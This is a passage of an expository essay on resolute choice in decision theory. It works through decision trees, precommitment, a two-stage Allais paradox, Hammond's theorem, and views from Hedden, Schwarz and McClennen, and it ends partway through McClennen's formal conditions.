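# Resolute Choice: How Prior Commitments Change Later Decisions

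## Plans, decision trees and what a commitment changes

Resolute choice is the view, in decision theory and the philosophy of action, that an agent that has adopted a good plan can be rational in carrying it out even if, without the plan, it would have chosen something else when the time came. Opponents reply that the plan is in the past, and that a rational agent considers only what it can still bring about. The disagreement arises wherever one decision sets up another, as when a person saves for old age or decides whether to keep a promise after the other side has done its part.

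The decision theory used here is normative. It concerns which combinations of preference, belief and choice are rational, regardless of what people actually do. Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), call it a minimal account of rationality because it takes an agent's desires as given and examines only how they fit together. Much of the theory concerns single decisions. Plans matter when an agent faces several decisions in a row, and the standard tool for analysing these is a diagram called a decision tree.

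### Trees, plans and prospects

A decision tree represents a problem in which decisions are made over time. It has choice nodes, where the agent chooses what to do, chance nodes, where chance determines what happens, and outcomes at the ends of the branches. Ulysses' voyage past the Sirens in Homer's *Odyssey* can be drawn as a small tree. At the first choice node, before sailing, Ulysses can have his crew tie him to the mast or sail unbound. If they tie him up, he gets home to Ithaca but suffers some humiliation. If he sails unbound, he reaches a second choice node within earshot of the Sirens, where he can continue home or stay on their island for good.

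Before he sets out, Ulysses prefers getting home untied to getting home tied to the mast, and prefers either to staying on the island. He knows that the song will change his mind, so he will want to stay when he reaches the second node.

A plan specifies what to choose at every choice node the agent might reach. Ulysses can have himself tied up, sail free and stay with the Sirens, or sail free and continue home. The best plan *ex ante*, meaning as judged from the start of the tree, is to sail free and continue home, but he will not carry it out. An agent is dynamically consistent when its choice at each node it reaches matches what it planned to choose there, so an untied Ulysses would not be dynamically consistent.

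This story has no chance nodes. When a decision tree has them, a plan leads to a prospect, which is a set of possible outcomes and their probabilities. For example, a plan to bet $10 on a fair coin toss leads to an even chance of winning or losing $10. Comparing plans ex ante means comparing the prospects they lead to.

### What an earlier commitment can change

An agent that foresees trouble at a later node can act now in ways that change its later options, the payoffs of those options, what other people expect and do, or its own reasons for choosing. People use "commitment" for all of these, so it helps to distinguish them.

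The rope removes an option, since Ulysses has no second choice node once the crew have tied the knots. A gentler commitment leaves the options in place and changes their payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a worker who always means to save for retirement but prefers one more small indulgence whenever payday arrives. The worker signs up for a scheme that moves part of each salary into a fund, with a month's notice to leave and a stiff penalty for withdrawals. The worker can still spend the money, but doing so now costs enough that the worker no longer wants to. Both devices are forms of binding, which means making a commitment that removes later options or attaches outside penalties to them.

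The modern analysis of binding dates from the 1950s. The economist Strotz (1955) opened *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* with an epigraph from the *Odyssey*, in which the hero asks to be bound. Strotz asked whether a consumer who draws up the best spending plan today will still follow it next year if nothing unexpected happens. He concluded that in general the consumer will not. Such a person can "precommit", either irrevocably or by arranging a penalty for later misbehaviour. Strotz thought people did this all the time and even paid for it. He cited insurance policies and Christmas Clubs, savings schemes whose returns were too low to explain their popularity. He also took his own salary in twelve instalments, though he could have taken it in nine and earned interest. He was puzzled that people did not bind themselves more often, and attributed this to uncertainty,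 since someone who does not know what next year will bring also has reason to pay to keep options open.

A year later the economist Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described the same manoeuvre used to influence another person. A buyer values a house at $20,000 and would like to get it for $16,000. The seller knows both figures, so the buyer is unlikely to persuade him by merely announcing that $16,000 is the limit. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him. The seller can see this and accepts $16,000. The bet changes the buyer's payoffs, but he gains only through its effect on the seller, so the seller has to know about it. In Schelling's view, a secret bet would needlessly limit the buyer's flexibility. Even a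 bet the seller knows about may fail, since he can offer the third party a small sum to call it off.

Schelling also considered a buyer who makes no bet and is simply resolved not to pay more than $16,000. He left open whether a seller who believes this and yields has been fooled. In this case, the buyer's resolve affects the outcome only through the seller's expectations. The case does not settle whether, if the seller had held out, the buyer would have had any reason to refuse to pay $17,000 for a house worth $20,000 to him.

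A resolution is a commitment made only by deciding. It leaves the later options and outside payoffs unchanged, and nobody else need know of it, so it could change what the agent ought to do only by changing the agent's reasons. Strotz thought it could not, writing that to keep following a plan because it was once the best one is "not rational if that plan is not the optimal one at the present date". The philosophers Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen have answered that it can. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dynamic choice, they share the idea that adopting a plan can affect what it is rational to do even when the plan does not affect the payoffs. Some of their views extend this idea to the toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire pays someone merely for intending to drink a mild poison.

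The boundary between payoffs and reasons is less clear than the examples suggest. The same entry treats a promise to a friend as one more incentive if the saver strongly dislikes breaking promises. If the saver dislikes breaking private resolutions just as much, resolving might also look like a change in payoffs. The parties disagree about whether to describe it that way. A clean test should start with an agent that cares only about money and probabilities, in a decision tree that involves nobody else.

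### Expected utility and Independence

The standard account of how such an agent should compare prospects is expected utility theory. It assigns each outcome a number, its utility, and ranks prospects by the probability-weighted average of those numbers. If a prospect yields outcomes O₁, O₂ and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its expected utility is

EU = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + …

The utilities come from the agent's own preferences. Steele and Stefánsson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagine someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam as a holiday destination. If this traveller finds a guaranteed trip to Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then on a scale where Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok has utility 3/4. Utility need not be proportional to money. An agent for whom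 the second thousand dollars matters less than the first will turn down some gambles that would gain money on average, and this is consistent with expected utility theory.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that an agent's preferences fit this formula exactly when they satisfy four axioms. Completeness means that the agent can compare any two prospects. Transitivity means that if the agent ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, it also ranks C at least as high as A. Continuity means, roughly, that for any gain, the agent would risk any outcome, however bad, if the chance of it were small enough.

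The remaining axiom, Independence, is the one that matters for resolute choice. Two prospects, A and B, can each be mixed with a third prospect C, so that the agent gets A (or B) with probability p and C otherwise. If p is the same in both mixtures, an agent that satisfies Independence ranks the mixtures in the same order as A and B, whatever C is.

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais found pairs of choices in which many people violate this axiom, even though it is hard to argue with when stated like that. On reflection, they see nothing wrong with their choices.

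### A two-stage version of the Allais paradox

Suppose an official draws one of 100 numbered tickets. The 66 tickets numbered 35 to 100 pay $0 and end the game. If the official draws one of the other 34, the agent reaches a choice node, where it can take $2,400 for sure or have the official draw again from those 34 tickets. The second draw pays $2,500 for tickets 2 to 34 and nothing for ticket 1, so it gives the agent a 33/34 chance of $2,500.

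The agent has two plans. The safe plan is to take the $2,400 on reaching the node, and the risky plan is to gamble there. At the outset, the safe plan gives a 34% chance of $2,400. The risky plan gives a 33% chance of $2,500, because 34/100 × 33/34 = 33/100. Their expected monetary values are $816 and $825.

In a second tree, the 66 tickets pay $2,400 instead of $0, and everything else stays the same. The safe plan now guarantees $2,400, while the risky plan has a 1 in 100 chance of paying nothing.

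| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tree, safe plan | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |
| First tree, risky plan | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Second tree, safe plan | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Second tree, risky plan | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |

Many people prefer the risky plan's prospect in the first tree and the safe plan's in the second. When $2,400 is guaranteed, even a small risk of getting nothing seems too much to accept for an extra $100. When the agent will probably get nothing anyway, one more losing ticket seems to matter little. But within each tree the two plans differ only on tickets 1 to 34, and they differ there in the same way in both trees. Independence requires an agent to disregard the last column, where the two plans in each tree have the same outcome, so an agent cannot satisfy the axiom and have both preferences.

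The Allais pattern is common, though far from universal. *Genetic Factors of Individual Differences in Decision Making in Economic Behavior*, a Japanese twin study, put a pair of Allais questions to 1,199 people, and 49% showed the pattern. Another 26% chose the riskier option both times and 18% the safer one, as Independence allows, while 6% violated the axiom in the opposite direction. Related findings have also held up. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020) reran the choice problems behind prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's descriptive theory, with 4,098 people in 19 countries, and 94% of the items replicated, though sometimes with weaker effects. These results don't show that Allais preferences are rational, but they do show that a theory of rational planning with nothing to offer people who have them leaves out a large share of people.

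Such preferences can cause practical trouble in a decision tree, though not in a one-shot lottery. Someone may prefer the risky plan in the first tree but, on reaching the node, prefer the certain $2,400. This person's later choice then conflicts with the plan, even though no temptation has arisen and their tastes have not changed. Only the draw has taken place, and they knew about it from the beginning.

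Suppose, for example, that an agent values any prospect at its expected money, minus $30 if the prospect includes a chance of ending up with nothing. At the start of the first tree both plans include such a chance, so the risky plan is worth $825 − $30 = $795 and the safe one $816 − $30 = $786. The agent prefers the risky plan by $9. At the node the gamble has an expected value of about $2,426, but the $30 deduction reduces it to $2,396, so the agent now prefers the certain $2,400. In the second tree the agent prefers the safe plan from the start ($2,400 against $2,379) and still prefers it at the node, so it has no conflict.

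### Three choosers in the same tree

A naive chooser takes the first step of the plan it now likes best, without asking whether it will follow through. In the first tree, it likes the risky plan best, so it enters the lottery expecting to gamble. If the draw goes well, it reaches the node, where it prefers the $2,400 and takes it. So from the start it actually faced a 34% chance of $2,400, the prospect it had ranked lower.

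A sophisticated chooser predicts its later choices by working back from the end of the tree, then picks the best plan it expects to carry out. Strotz called this approach consistent planning and recommended it to people who cannot precommit. Such a person's task is to find "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". The sophisticated chooser predicts that it will take the $2,400 if it reaches the node, so it rules out the risky plan and enters the lottery with a 34% chance of $2,400. So far, its foresight has earned it no more than the naive chooser gets.

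Foresight helps an agent that can bind itself in advance. Suppose that before the draw the official will remove the $2,400 option from the node for $5. By the made-up rule, the sophisticated chooser values the risky plan, now enforceable, at $795 − $5 = $790, and what it will otherwise end up doing at $786. (Losing only the fee counts here as getting nothing.) It therefore pays the $5, and would pay anything up to $9. A penalty would also work. If the agent could sign a contract to forfeit $4 on taking the sure money, that option would be worth $2,396 at the node, slightly less than the gamble, so the agent would gamble and never pay the forfeit. More generally, anyone who strictly prefers the risky plan at the outset, expects to abandon it, and does not treat every last cent as decisive will give up some small sum to be held to it.

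A naive chooser declines the same offer because it sees no reason to pay for something it believes it will do anyway. An observer can use this difference to tell the two apart, and Siniscalchi (2010) based a formal definition of sophistication on such comparisons in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*. In the lottery example, a sophisticated agent is indifferent between the original tree and one without the gamble, because it knows it would not gamble. But it prefers a tree without the $2,400 to both. These rankings reveal that it expects to take the $2,400 if that option remains.

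A resolute chooser adopts the plan that is best ex ante and follows it, even where it would have chosen otherwise without the plan. It enters the lottery intending to gamble, and gambles when it reaches the node. Like the naive chooser, it turns down the offer of binding because it is confident that it will follow its plan, but the resolute chooser is right.

| Chooser | With no binding on offer | With binding on offer for $5 |
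|---|---|---|
| Naive | 34% chance of $2,400, having planned otherwise | Declines, with the same result |
| Sophisticated | 34% chance of $2,400, as foreseen | Pays, and gets a 33% chance of $2,500, less $5 on every ticket |
| Resolute | 33% chance of $2,500 | Declines, with the same result |

The right-hand column shows the main attraction of resolute choice. The sophisticated chooser that pays for binding and the resolute chooser both gamble at the same node for the same prize. Whichever ticket comes up, the sophisticated chooser is $5 poorer, because it paid the official to bind it to a plan that the resolute chooser follows without being bound.

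Avoiding a later choice can cost a good deal more. Siniscalchi describes a tree with 100 numbered balls in which an agent can guarantee itself $1 million by following a certain plan. This agent has the opposite weakness. If the ball is one of the first 11, it reaches a later node where it will give up the million for a gamble that pays $5 million on ten of those balls and nothing on the eleventh. At the start, it does not want to take that risk. The sophisticated agent therefore chooses a different first move, which pays $900,000 on the first 11 balls and $1 million on the rest, with no later choice. It accepts an 11% chance of being $100,000 worse off to avoid the node.

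Steele and Stefánsson doubt that resoluteness is a real alternative. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they ask what it could mean for an agent to choose against its own preferences to fulfil a plan, since a preference, as they understand it, already takes everything into account. If the agent cares about honouring its commitments, that concern belongs in the description of the outcomes, and the agent is then doing what it prefers after all. If the agent cannot help following the plan, it is not free to choose at the supposed choice node, and the tree is wrong. This is a serious challenge, and defenders of resolute choice need to explain what happens at the node. Saving the $5 fee is a good reason to want to be a resolute chooser before the draw, but it does not provide that explanation, because at the node the draw is over, the fee is saved whatever the agent does next, and the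 agent can still take the sure $2,400.

### Why an expected utility maximiser has no such conflict

Expected utility maximisers with stable preferences never get into this position, and a little algebra shows why. Let the 66 tickets pay some amount x, which may be $0 or $2,400 or anything else. The expected utility of the safe plan is 0.34·u($2,400) + 0.66·u(x). That of the risky plan is 0.33·u($2,500) + 0.01·u($0) + 0.66·u(x). When the agent subtracts one from the other, the terms in x cancel, and what remains is

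0.34 × [u($2,400) − (33/34)·u($2,500) − (1/34)·u($0)].

The expression in square brackets is the comparison the agent will make at the node. Reaching the node multiplies the difference by a positive constant, which cannot change its sign, so the agent prefers the safe plan at the start exactly when it will prefer the sure money at the node. This holds however risk-averse the agent is. With utilities of 0 for nothing, 0.98 for $2,400 and 1 for $2,500, for example, an agent takes the safe option at the node (0.98 against about 0.97) and prefers the safe plan at the start (0.3332 against 0.33). It gains nothing by binding itself, and all three ways of choosing lead it to the same option.

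As Siniscalchi makes explicit, the result depends on the agent keeping the same attitudes to risk and updating its beliefs in the standard Bayesian way. When it learns that the draw fell among the 34 tickets, for example, it raises the probability of each from 1/100 to 1/34. Ulysses may maximise expected utility both before and during the song, but his plan still collapses because his preferences change. Strotz's consumers stick to their plans if they discount the future at a constant rate, since the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is then the same in 1956 as in 1957. They have a problem related to Ulysses's if the nearer year gains weight as it approaches, because they then overspend.

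A plan can conflict with a later choice for either of two reasons. The agent's preferences may change along the way, or they may stay fixed but violate Independence, as in the lottery. The lottery is the clearest test of resolute choice, because an agent that abandons its plan there cannot justify doing so by pointing to a change in its preferences.

In the lottery example, the two trees are identical from the choice node onward. Both offer a sure $2,400 or a 33/34 chance of $2,500, so an agent that looks only at what lies ahead must choose the same way in both. But if it has Allais preferences, it will have planned differently for each tree, and will depart from one of those plans whichever option it chooses. The agent can avoid this by giving up the preferences, which is the lesson the economist Peter Hammond drew from his theorem deriving Independence from forward-looking choice. Or it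 can keep them and let its choice at the node depend on the plan that brought it there, as McClennen proposed, under conditions meant to keep resoluteness from becoming stubbornness.

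## The view that only what lies ahead counts

According to separability, what is rational at a node depends only on the part of the tree that the agent can still reach from it. For example, two people at the choice node of the two-stage lottery might have the same beliefs and the same attitude to risk. Each can take $2,400 or accept a 33/34 chance of $2,500. One decided an hour ago to gamble if she got this far, while the other has just taken over the seat of a friend who had to leave. Separability implies that what is rational for one is also rational for the other.

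There are good reasons to accept the principle. The first draw is over, and neither person can change it. The planner gets no reward for keeping her plan, and if she now thinks the $2,400 is better, keeping it means taking the option she considers worse. Bradley's *Pick the sugar* sets out an argument of this kind from the philosopher Adam Elga, who finds it unwelcome when a theory makes different demands on agents who face the same choice with the same current preferences.

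This view leads almost directly to sophisticated choice. If an agent will choose at each later node by considering only what then lies ahead, its present intentions will not change those later choices, so it should treat them as fixed when it plans.

### Hammond's theorem

The economist Peter Hammond wrote in 1976 about agents whose tastes change, such as the potential addict. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, used separability to argue for expected utility theory. His theorem concerns rules of behaviour, which specify one or more acceptable moves at every choice node of every tree. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, outlines three conditions on such a rule.

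An unrestricted domain means that the rule covers every logically possible finite tree with outcomes of the relevant kind. This includes the Allais trees, even if nobody is likely to offer the agent such a lottery. The proof needs this condition because it compares one tree with another.

Consistency in subtrees is the same condition as separability. It requires a rule to recommend the same moves from a node onward, whether that part of the tree is considered alone or as part of a larger tree. The two Allais trees differ only in what the other 66 tickets pay, so a rule that meets this condition must recommend the same move at the node in both.

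Hammond's first two conditions allow an agent with Allais preferences to take the $2,400 at both nodes, as a sophisticated chooser would, and keep its preferences about the lotteries as wholes. His third condition rules this out. He calls it consequentialism, though it concerns the shapes of decision trees and is not the ethical theory of that name. It requires that if two trees make the same prospects available, acceptable behaviour leads to the same prospects in both. The first Allais tree makes available a 34% chance of $2,400 or a 33% chance of $2,500. So does a simpler tree with a single choice between two lottery tickets with those chances. The agent must therefore end up with the same prospect in both trees. The same requirement applies to the second Allais tree and its single-choice counterpart.

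If the rule allows only the $2,400 at the node, then by consistency it does so in both two-stage trees, and the agent gets the safe plan's prospect in each. By consequentialism, the agent must then choose the safe prospect in both one-shot choices as well. If the rule allows only the gamble, the agent must choose the risky prospect in both. If it allows either move, it must allow either prospect in both. So no such rule can allow only the risky prospect in the first choice and only the safe one in the second, which is the Allais pattern. The argument does not depend on the particular sums or probabilities, so it applies to any two prospects mixed with any third, which gives Independence.

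The same conditions rule out cycles. Suppose an agent always takes A over B, B over C and C over A. When all three are on offer, the agent must find at least one acceptable, say A. Now suppose the choice comes in two steps, so that the agent can take B at once or go on to a node where it chooses between A and C. The available outcomes are the same, so by consequentialism A must still be an acceptable result. But at the second node the agent takes C, so it never ends up with A. Similar trees exclude B and C, which leaves no acceptable option. Hammond proves more generally that the agent's behaviour reveals a complete and transitive ordering. If small changes in probability also never make an acceptable option abruptly unacceptable, the agent maximises expected utility.

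The theorem covers only trees in which every branch at a chance node has a positive probability. If the official had no chance of drawing one of the 34 tickets, both plans would lead to the same prospect, so consequentialism would make both acceptable. Consistency would then make the $2,400 and the gamble equally acceptable to someone choosing directly between them. Hammond (2026) notes in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* that the agent would have to be indifferent between all prospects.

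### Which premise to give up

An agent can keep its Allais preferences by rejecting either of two premises. A resolute chooser gets the same prospect from the two-stage tree as from the one-shot choice, so it satisfies consequentialism, but it chooses differently at two identical nodes. A sophisticated chooser makes the same choice at identical nodes but violates consequentialism, because it picks the 33% chance of $2,500 in the one-shot choice and ends up with the 34% chance of $2,400 in the two-stage tree. Hammond's theorem is therefore an argument that rational people do not have Allais preferences, not a defense of sophisticated choice for people who do.

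In his 1992 paper, Hammond objects that decision theorists usually collapse a problem spread over time into a single choice of plan, although real decisions leave people free to change their minds. This is a good reason to accept consistency in subtrees but a poor one to accept consequentialism, which treats a two-stage tree as equivalent to a single choice between its plans. If the agent can change its mind at the later choice node, choosing the risky plan at the start does not guarantee it the risky prospect, so the two trees do not offer the same options.

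The philosophers Isaac Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld defended sophisticated choice without accepting Hammond's ordering. Seidenfeld proposed in 1988 that an agent should predict what it will find acceptable at later nodes and remove everything else from its present options. He argued that giving up Independence makes such an agent incoherent in a way that giving up ordering does not.

The made-up rule from the lottery, which deducts $30 for any chance of ending up with nothing, illustrates the problem. At the node, the gamble is worth $2,396.47 to the agent, so it would be indifferent between the gamble and that sum in cash. Before the draw, however, it prefers a 34% chance of reaching the gamble, worth $795, to a 34% chance of $2,396.47 in cash, worth $784.80. The agent would therefore pay $10 at the start to have the gamble waiting at the node instead of the cash, even though it knows it will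 be indifferent between them when it gets there.

Levi's alternative was an agent with several unreconciled ways of valuing outcomes, which may choose any option that comes out best on at least one of them. Such an agent has no complete ordering, and this can also cost it money. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, describes someone who cannot rank a scuba trip against a safari, even when $50 is added to either one. One box holds a scuba ticket and another holds a safari ticket. This person puts $50 in one of the boxes and later takes one of them. If they put the money in with the scuba ticket, they may still take the safari box, because they don't consider the safari worse than the scuba trip plus $50. They then have a safari without $50, when they could have had a safari with it.

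If all four combinations had been available at once, this person would never have chosen a holiday without the money, so they too violate Hammond's consequentialism. Bradley thinks taking the box without the money is irrational. Hedden allows it, and Bradley suggests that Seidenfeld would too, for different reasons.

The theorem also concerns only behaviour. Grilo (2026) points out in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* that a rule accepting either of two options may reflect indifference or an inability to compare them. The $50 helps to distinguish these cases, because it would decide the choice for someone who was merely indifferent.

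### Trees that grow new branches

Hammond's theorem applies to agents that know the whole decision tree. His 2026 paper drops this assumption and returns to the Sirens. Sailors who have never heard of them see two routes, a short one past the island and a detour that gets them home late. They take the short one, reach a choice they did not know they would face, and die on the island. A sophisticated sailor who knows about the song takes the detour because he does not trust himself to resist it. Then the sorceress Circe tells Odysseus (Ulysses) that the ship can pass safely if everyone plugs their ears with wax. She then adds another option, which is for the crew to tie him up with rope so that he can listen. The sophisticated sailor accepted a delay to avoid a later choice, but he could have taken the short route safely if he had known about wax.

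Hammond calls a tree that grows like this "enlivened". The agent cannot draw the later versions in advance, because they contain possibilities it has not thought of. It can cut the tree off where its analysis runs out and assign each missing part an estimated value. Chess programs do something similar with positions they cannot play out to the end. The agent then maximises expected utility in the shortened tree and makes one move. Before the next move it drops the branches it can no longer reach and adds whatever it has learned.

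This is a practical argument for reconsidering at each node, since a plan made at the start cannot cover branches that appear later. Hammond gives the example of Vladimir Kramnik, the world chess champion, who lost a game to the program Deep Fritz in 2006 by making a queen move that allowed checkmate on the next turn. Kramnik had worked out the line five moves earlier and rechecked it after every move. Hammond suggests that Kramnik was so fixed on his plan that he failed to update his assessment of the position. But a resolute chooser can also revise a plan when the tree differs from the one they planned for. The dispute is about cases like the lottery, where everything happens as the agent foresaw.

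Binding oneself in advance is also a greater drawback when the decision tree can grow. Hammond quotes the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who wrote in 1974 that the expected benefits of an irreversible decision should be adjusted for the options it removes. For example, the rope that protects Odysseus from the Sirens would also keep him from escaping if the ship hit a rock.

The 2026 paper also makes a stronger claim, that dynamic consistency holds by construction. In Hammond's account, nothing settles what an agent does at a node until the agent gets there, and his theory describes its behaviour "without reference to any previous intentions or plans". Because the theory leaves plans out, they cannot conflict with what the agent does. But it also leaves out the resolute chooser, whose behaviour at the node depends on its plan. Hammond's construction gives no argument against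 someone who thinks that plans matter there.

### Whether a plan is an option

Hedden's argument starts from what an agent's options are. If "ought" is to guide people, an option must be something the agent can do and believes to be fully under its control. Its options must also depend only on its present beliefs and desires. Hedden imagines a hiker at a swollen creek who could get across but seriously doubts it. Telling the hiker to ford the creek would be poor guidance, and nobody would call the hiker irrational for looking for another crossing. Most ordinary actions can raise the same problem because their success depends partly on things outside the agent's control. Hedden concludes that an agent's options at any moment are just the decisions it can make at that moment.

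On this view, an agent's options include deciding on a plan but not carrying out the whole plan. The agent should compare its possible decisions by what it expects each to lead to. If the lottery agent expects to take the $2,400 whatever it decides now, deciding on the risky plan is worth $786, the same as deciding on the safe one. If it expects its decision to settle what it does at the node, deciding on the risky plan is worth $795, and it ought to decide on that plan.

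Hedden's account of options belongs to a broader view, time-slice rationality, which holds that the requirements of rationality apply to an agent at a time and never to its whole history. He holds this view because he thinks what people ought to do should depend on their present state of mind. That reason alone does not exclude plans, since someone who remembers planning to gamble, and still intends to, has that intention in her present state of mind. Hedden excludes the intention by counting only beliefs and desires, and a defender of resolute choice can ask why intentions should not count too.

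In *Objects of Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz (2020) is not fully satisfied with the proposal that options are inner acts such as decisions. He holds that an agent can do something if some available decision would bring it about. By that test, the lottery agent can carry out the risky plan if deciding on it now would lead it to gamble later. Whether the decision would have this effect depends on the agent's psychology, and does not settle whether gambling at the node would be rational.

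Hedden's view is also a problem for Hammond, because if a whole plan is not an option, a two-stage tree does not make the prospects of all its plans available to the agent, and Hammond's comparison with the one-shot choice fails. Both think an agent should look ahead, but Hammond takes the problems that Allais preferences cause over time as a reason to give them up, while Hedden thinks such problems never show by themselves that a preference is irrational.

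### Binding and intending

In a recent blog post, Anthony DiGiovanni defends time-slice rationality against the idea that an earlier decision can settle what it is rational to do later. He treats the agent at two times as two decision-makers who mostly share their values but have different evidence. The earlier one may bind the later one, and ought to if it can prevent a loss that way. But he thinks an intention alone no more obliges the later one to act than declaring support for a social norm obliges other people to follow it.

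People do often follow through on their intentions. DiGiovanni replies that usually nothing relevant has changed since they formed the intention, or the intention itself produces the behaviour and leaves nothing to decide. In other cases, the earlier self has changed how the later options feel. Someone who has worked up the willpower to go to the gym finds it harder to turn back than to exercise, and someone who has promised to keep a secret would feel guilty about revealing it. None of these explanations applies to a lottery agent that cares only about money and probabilities, because the draw has changed its evidence and it still has a choice to make.

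A critic may ask why this agent should pay $5 to have the $2,400 removed when it could simply gamble. DiGiovanni considers a similar question about a stranded traveller who can get a lift only if he will pay on reaching the city. The traveller would gladly set up a costly device to force himself to pay, so why not just pay without it? DiGiovanni compares the traveller to the traveller's mother, who values his survival as much as he does. She meets him and the driver in the city, and the driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5. Her son is already safe, so she has no reason to do it. The comparison explains how the view works, but it will not persuade a critic, because the mother never planned to pay and the two sides disagree about whether having planned to pay makes a difference.

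In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz describes a case in which an agent would not do better if it could choose a whole plan at once. He calls a plan choosable if an agent could rationally pick it from a list of all the plans, and implementable if the agent could rationally choose each of its acts when the time came. In causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they would bring about, a choosable plan may not be implementable, even if the agent has stable desires and learns nothing relevant along the way.

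In Schwarz's example, an agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box, which is empty. A predictor has put $100 in the closed box if she foresaw that he would take only that box, and nothing if she foresaw that he would take both. He may also decide by tossing a coin, and she cannot foresee how it will land. He then bets on whether she correctly foresaw how many boxes he took. A bet that she was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that she was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

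An agent that makes these decisions one at a time can take the single box, bet that the predictor was right and collect $125. An agent that has to pick a whole plan cannot settle on the same choices. Once he is confident that the $100 is in the box, taking both boxes and betting that the predictor was wrong looks better, because it would pay $175. The only plan he can rationally settle on is to toss the coin and bet that the predictor was wrong, which is worth $75 on average. So the power to choose a whole plan costs him $50 on average, because it changes what the predictor foresees.

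Such cases are unusual. On a more permissive version of causal decision theory, an agent may choose any option that does best assuming the agent will choose it. Schwarz proves that, on this version, choosable plans are implementable if the agent is certain what it would do later after each move it might make now, and if a more technical condition holds. His result does not cover the lottery, where the agent learns the result of the draw after making the plan but before making the choice.

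### Misfortune or a limit on control

People who hold that only what lies ahead counts accept that an agent who chooses this way can end up worse off than if it had followed a plan available to it. Hedden calls a series of acts tragic if, at every point, the agent prefers some other series that it could have performed. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a 20-year-old Russian nobleman is a fervent leftist who knows that by middle age he will be just as fervent on the right. At 60 he will inherit $100,000. He can sign a contract now that will give $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at 60 he can give $50,000 to right-wing ones. Each gift looks best to him when he makes it, whatever he does about the other. But together the gifts cancel out and use up the inheritance, and at both ages he would rather make neither gift than both.

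Hedden denies that the nobleman must have been irrational. He compares the young man and the old one to the two players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. When both betray, few people conclude that the pair has acted irrationally as a group. If the young man believed he could settle both gifts by deciding now, and did not do it, he made a mistake. But if he believed he had no such power, or tried to use it and turned out not to have it, each decision may have been the right one when he made it.

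Another of Hedden's cases supports him more strongly. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to someone one by one. Anyone who eats infinitely many slices goes to hell. Everyone else goes to heaven and is better off for each slice eaten. A single slice never makes the difference between heaven and hell, so eating it is always better than refusing it. Yet a person who eats every slice goes to hell, and it is hard to say which slice was the mistake.

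The lottery is a harder test for this reply, since the agent has no later self with different tastes and nothing external stops it from gambling at the node. It pays the official $5 because it expects to consider only what lies ahead once it gets there. Only its own standard of rationality limits its control. Given that limit, paying is the right decision, and the lost $5 is not evidence of a mistake. But the limit doesn't show that the standard is correct, since a resolute chooser has a different standard and does not have this problem.

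Hedden leaves some room for this criticism. He discusses a professor who turns down an invitation to write an article because he expects to procrastinate if he accepts. Hedden thinks the professor ought to decline, but if weakness of will is a failure of rationality, the professor may still be open to criticism for being unable to control his later selves. Hedden also mentions that one might treat the ability to bind oneself by deciding as a requirement of rationality. By that standard, a sophisticated chooser who lacked this ability would be defective even if he made every decision correctly.

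Defenders of separability have a stronger case once the agent reaches the node. The gamble is then worth $2,396.47 to the agent, so by its own valuation it loses $3.53 by gambling and gets nothing in return. Before the draw, being the kind of agent that would gamble was worth $9, but a trait can benefit an agent without being rational. Hedden points out that an inflated opinion of one's own talents tends to make people happier and more successful, and that this does not make an accurate opinion irrational.

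## McClennen's theory of resolute choice

Unlike Hedden, Edward McClennen thought we have reason to doubt a supposed requirement of rationality if it makes people do worse by their own standards. He developed this view in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), which derives the main axioms of expected utility theory from a few plausible conditions on choice in decision trees. He argues that agents whose preferences violate the axioms can reasonably drop one of these conditions, separability.

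McClennen was responding to Hammond's theorem, which leaves out plans. He included them, which let him split Hammond's consequentialism into separate requirements that an agent can accept or reject one at a time. The economist Gianna Lotito states these requirements in symbols in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*.

### Four conditions

Let S be the set of plans available in a tree, and D(S) the plans the agent finds acceptable at the start, by whatever standard it uses. Each plan s leads to a prospect gₛ. G is the set of these prospects, and D(G) the ones the agent finds acceptable.

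When the agent reaches a later choice node n, only part of each plan remains to be carried out. It can sort these remaining parts in three ways:

- D(S)(n) contains the remaining parts of plans that the agent accepted at the start.
- D(S(n)) contains those it finds acceptable now that it has reached n.
- D(S(n)ᵈ) contains those it would find acceptable if the whole problem began at n, with no earlier moves and no other branches. The d stands for *de novo*.

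**Simple reduction** applies to trees in which the agent makes one choice at the start and chance does the rest. There, a plan is acceptable exactly when its prospect is:

s ∈ D(S) if and only if gₛ ∈ D(G).

An agent violates this condition if, for example, it prefers one draw to two draws that give the same overall chances.

**Normal-form/extensive-form coincidence** compares choosing step by step with choosing a whole plan at once. Take any tree and build a second version in which the agent picks a plan at the start and a machine carries it out. If s* and S* are the counterparts of s and S in this version, then

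s ∈ D(S) if and only if s* ∈ D(S*).

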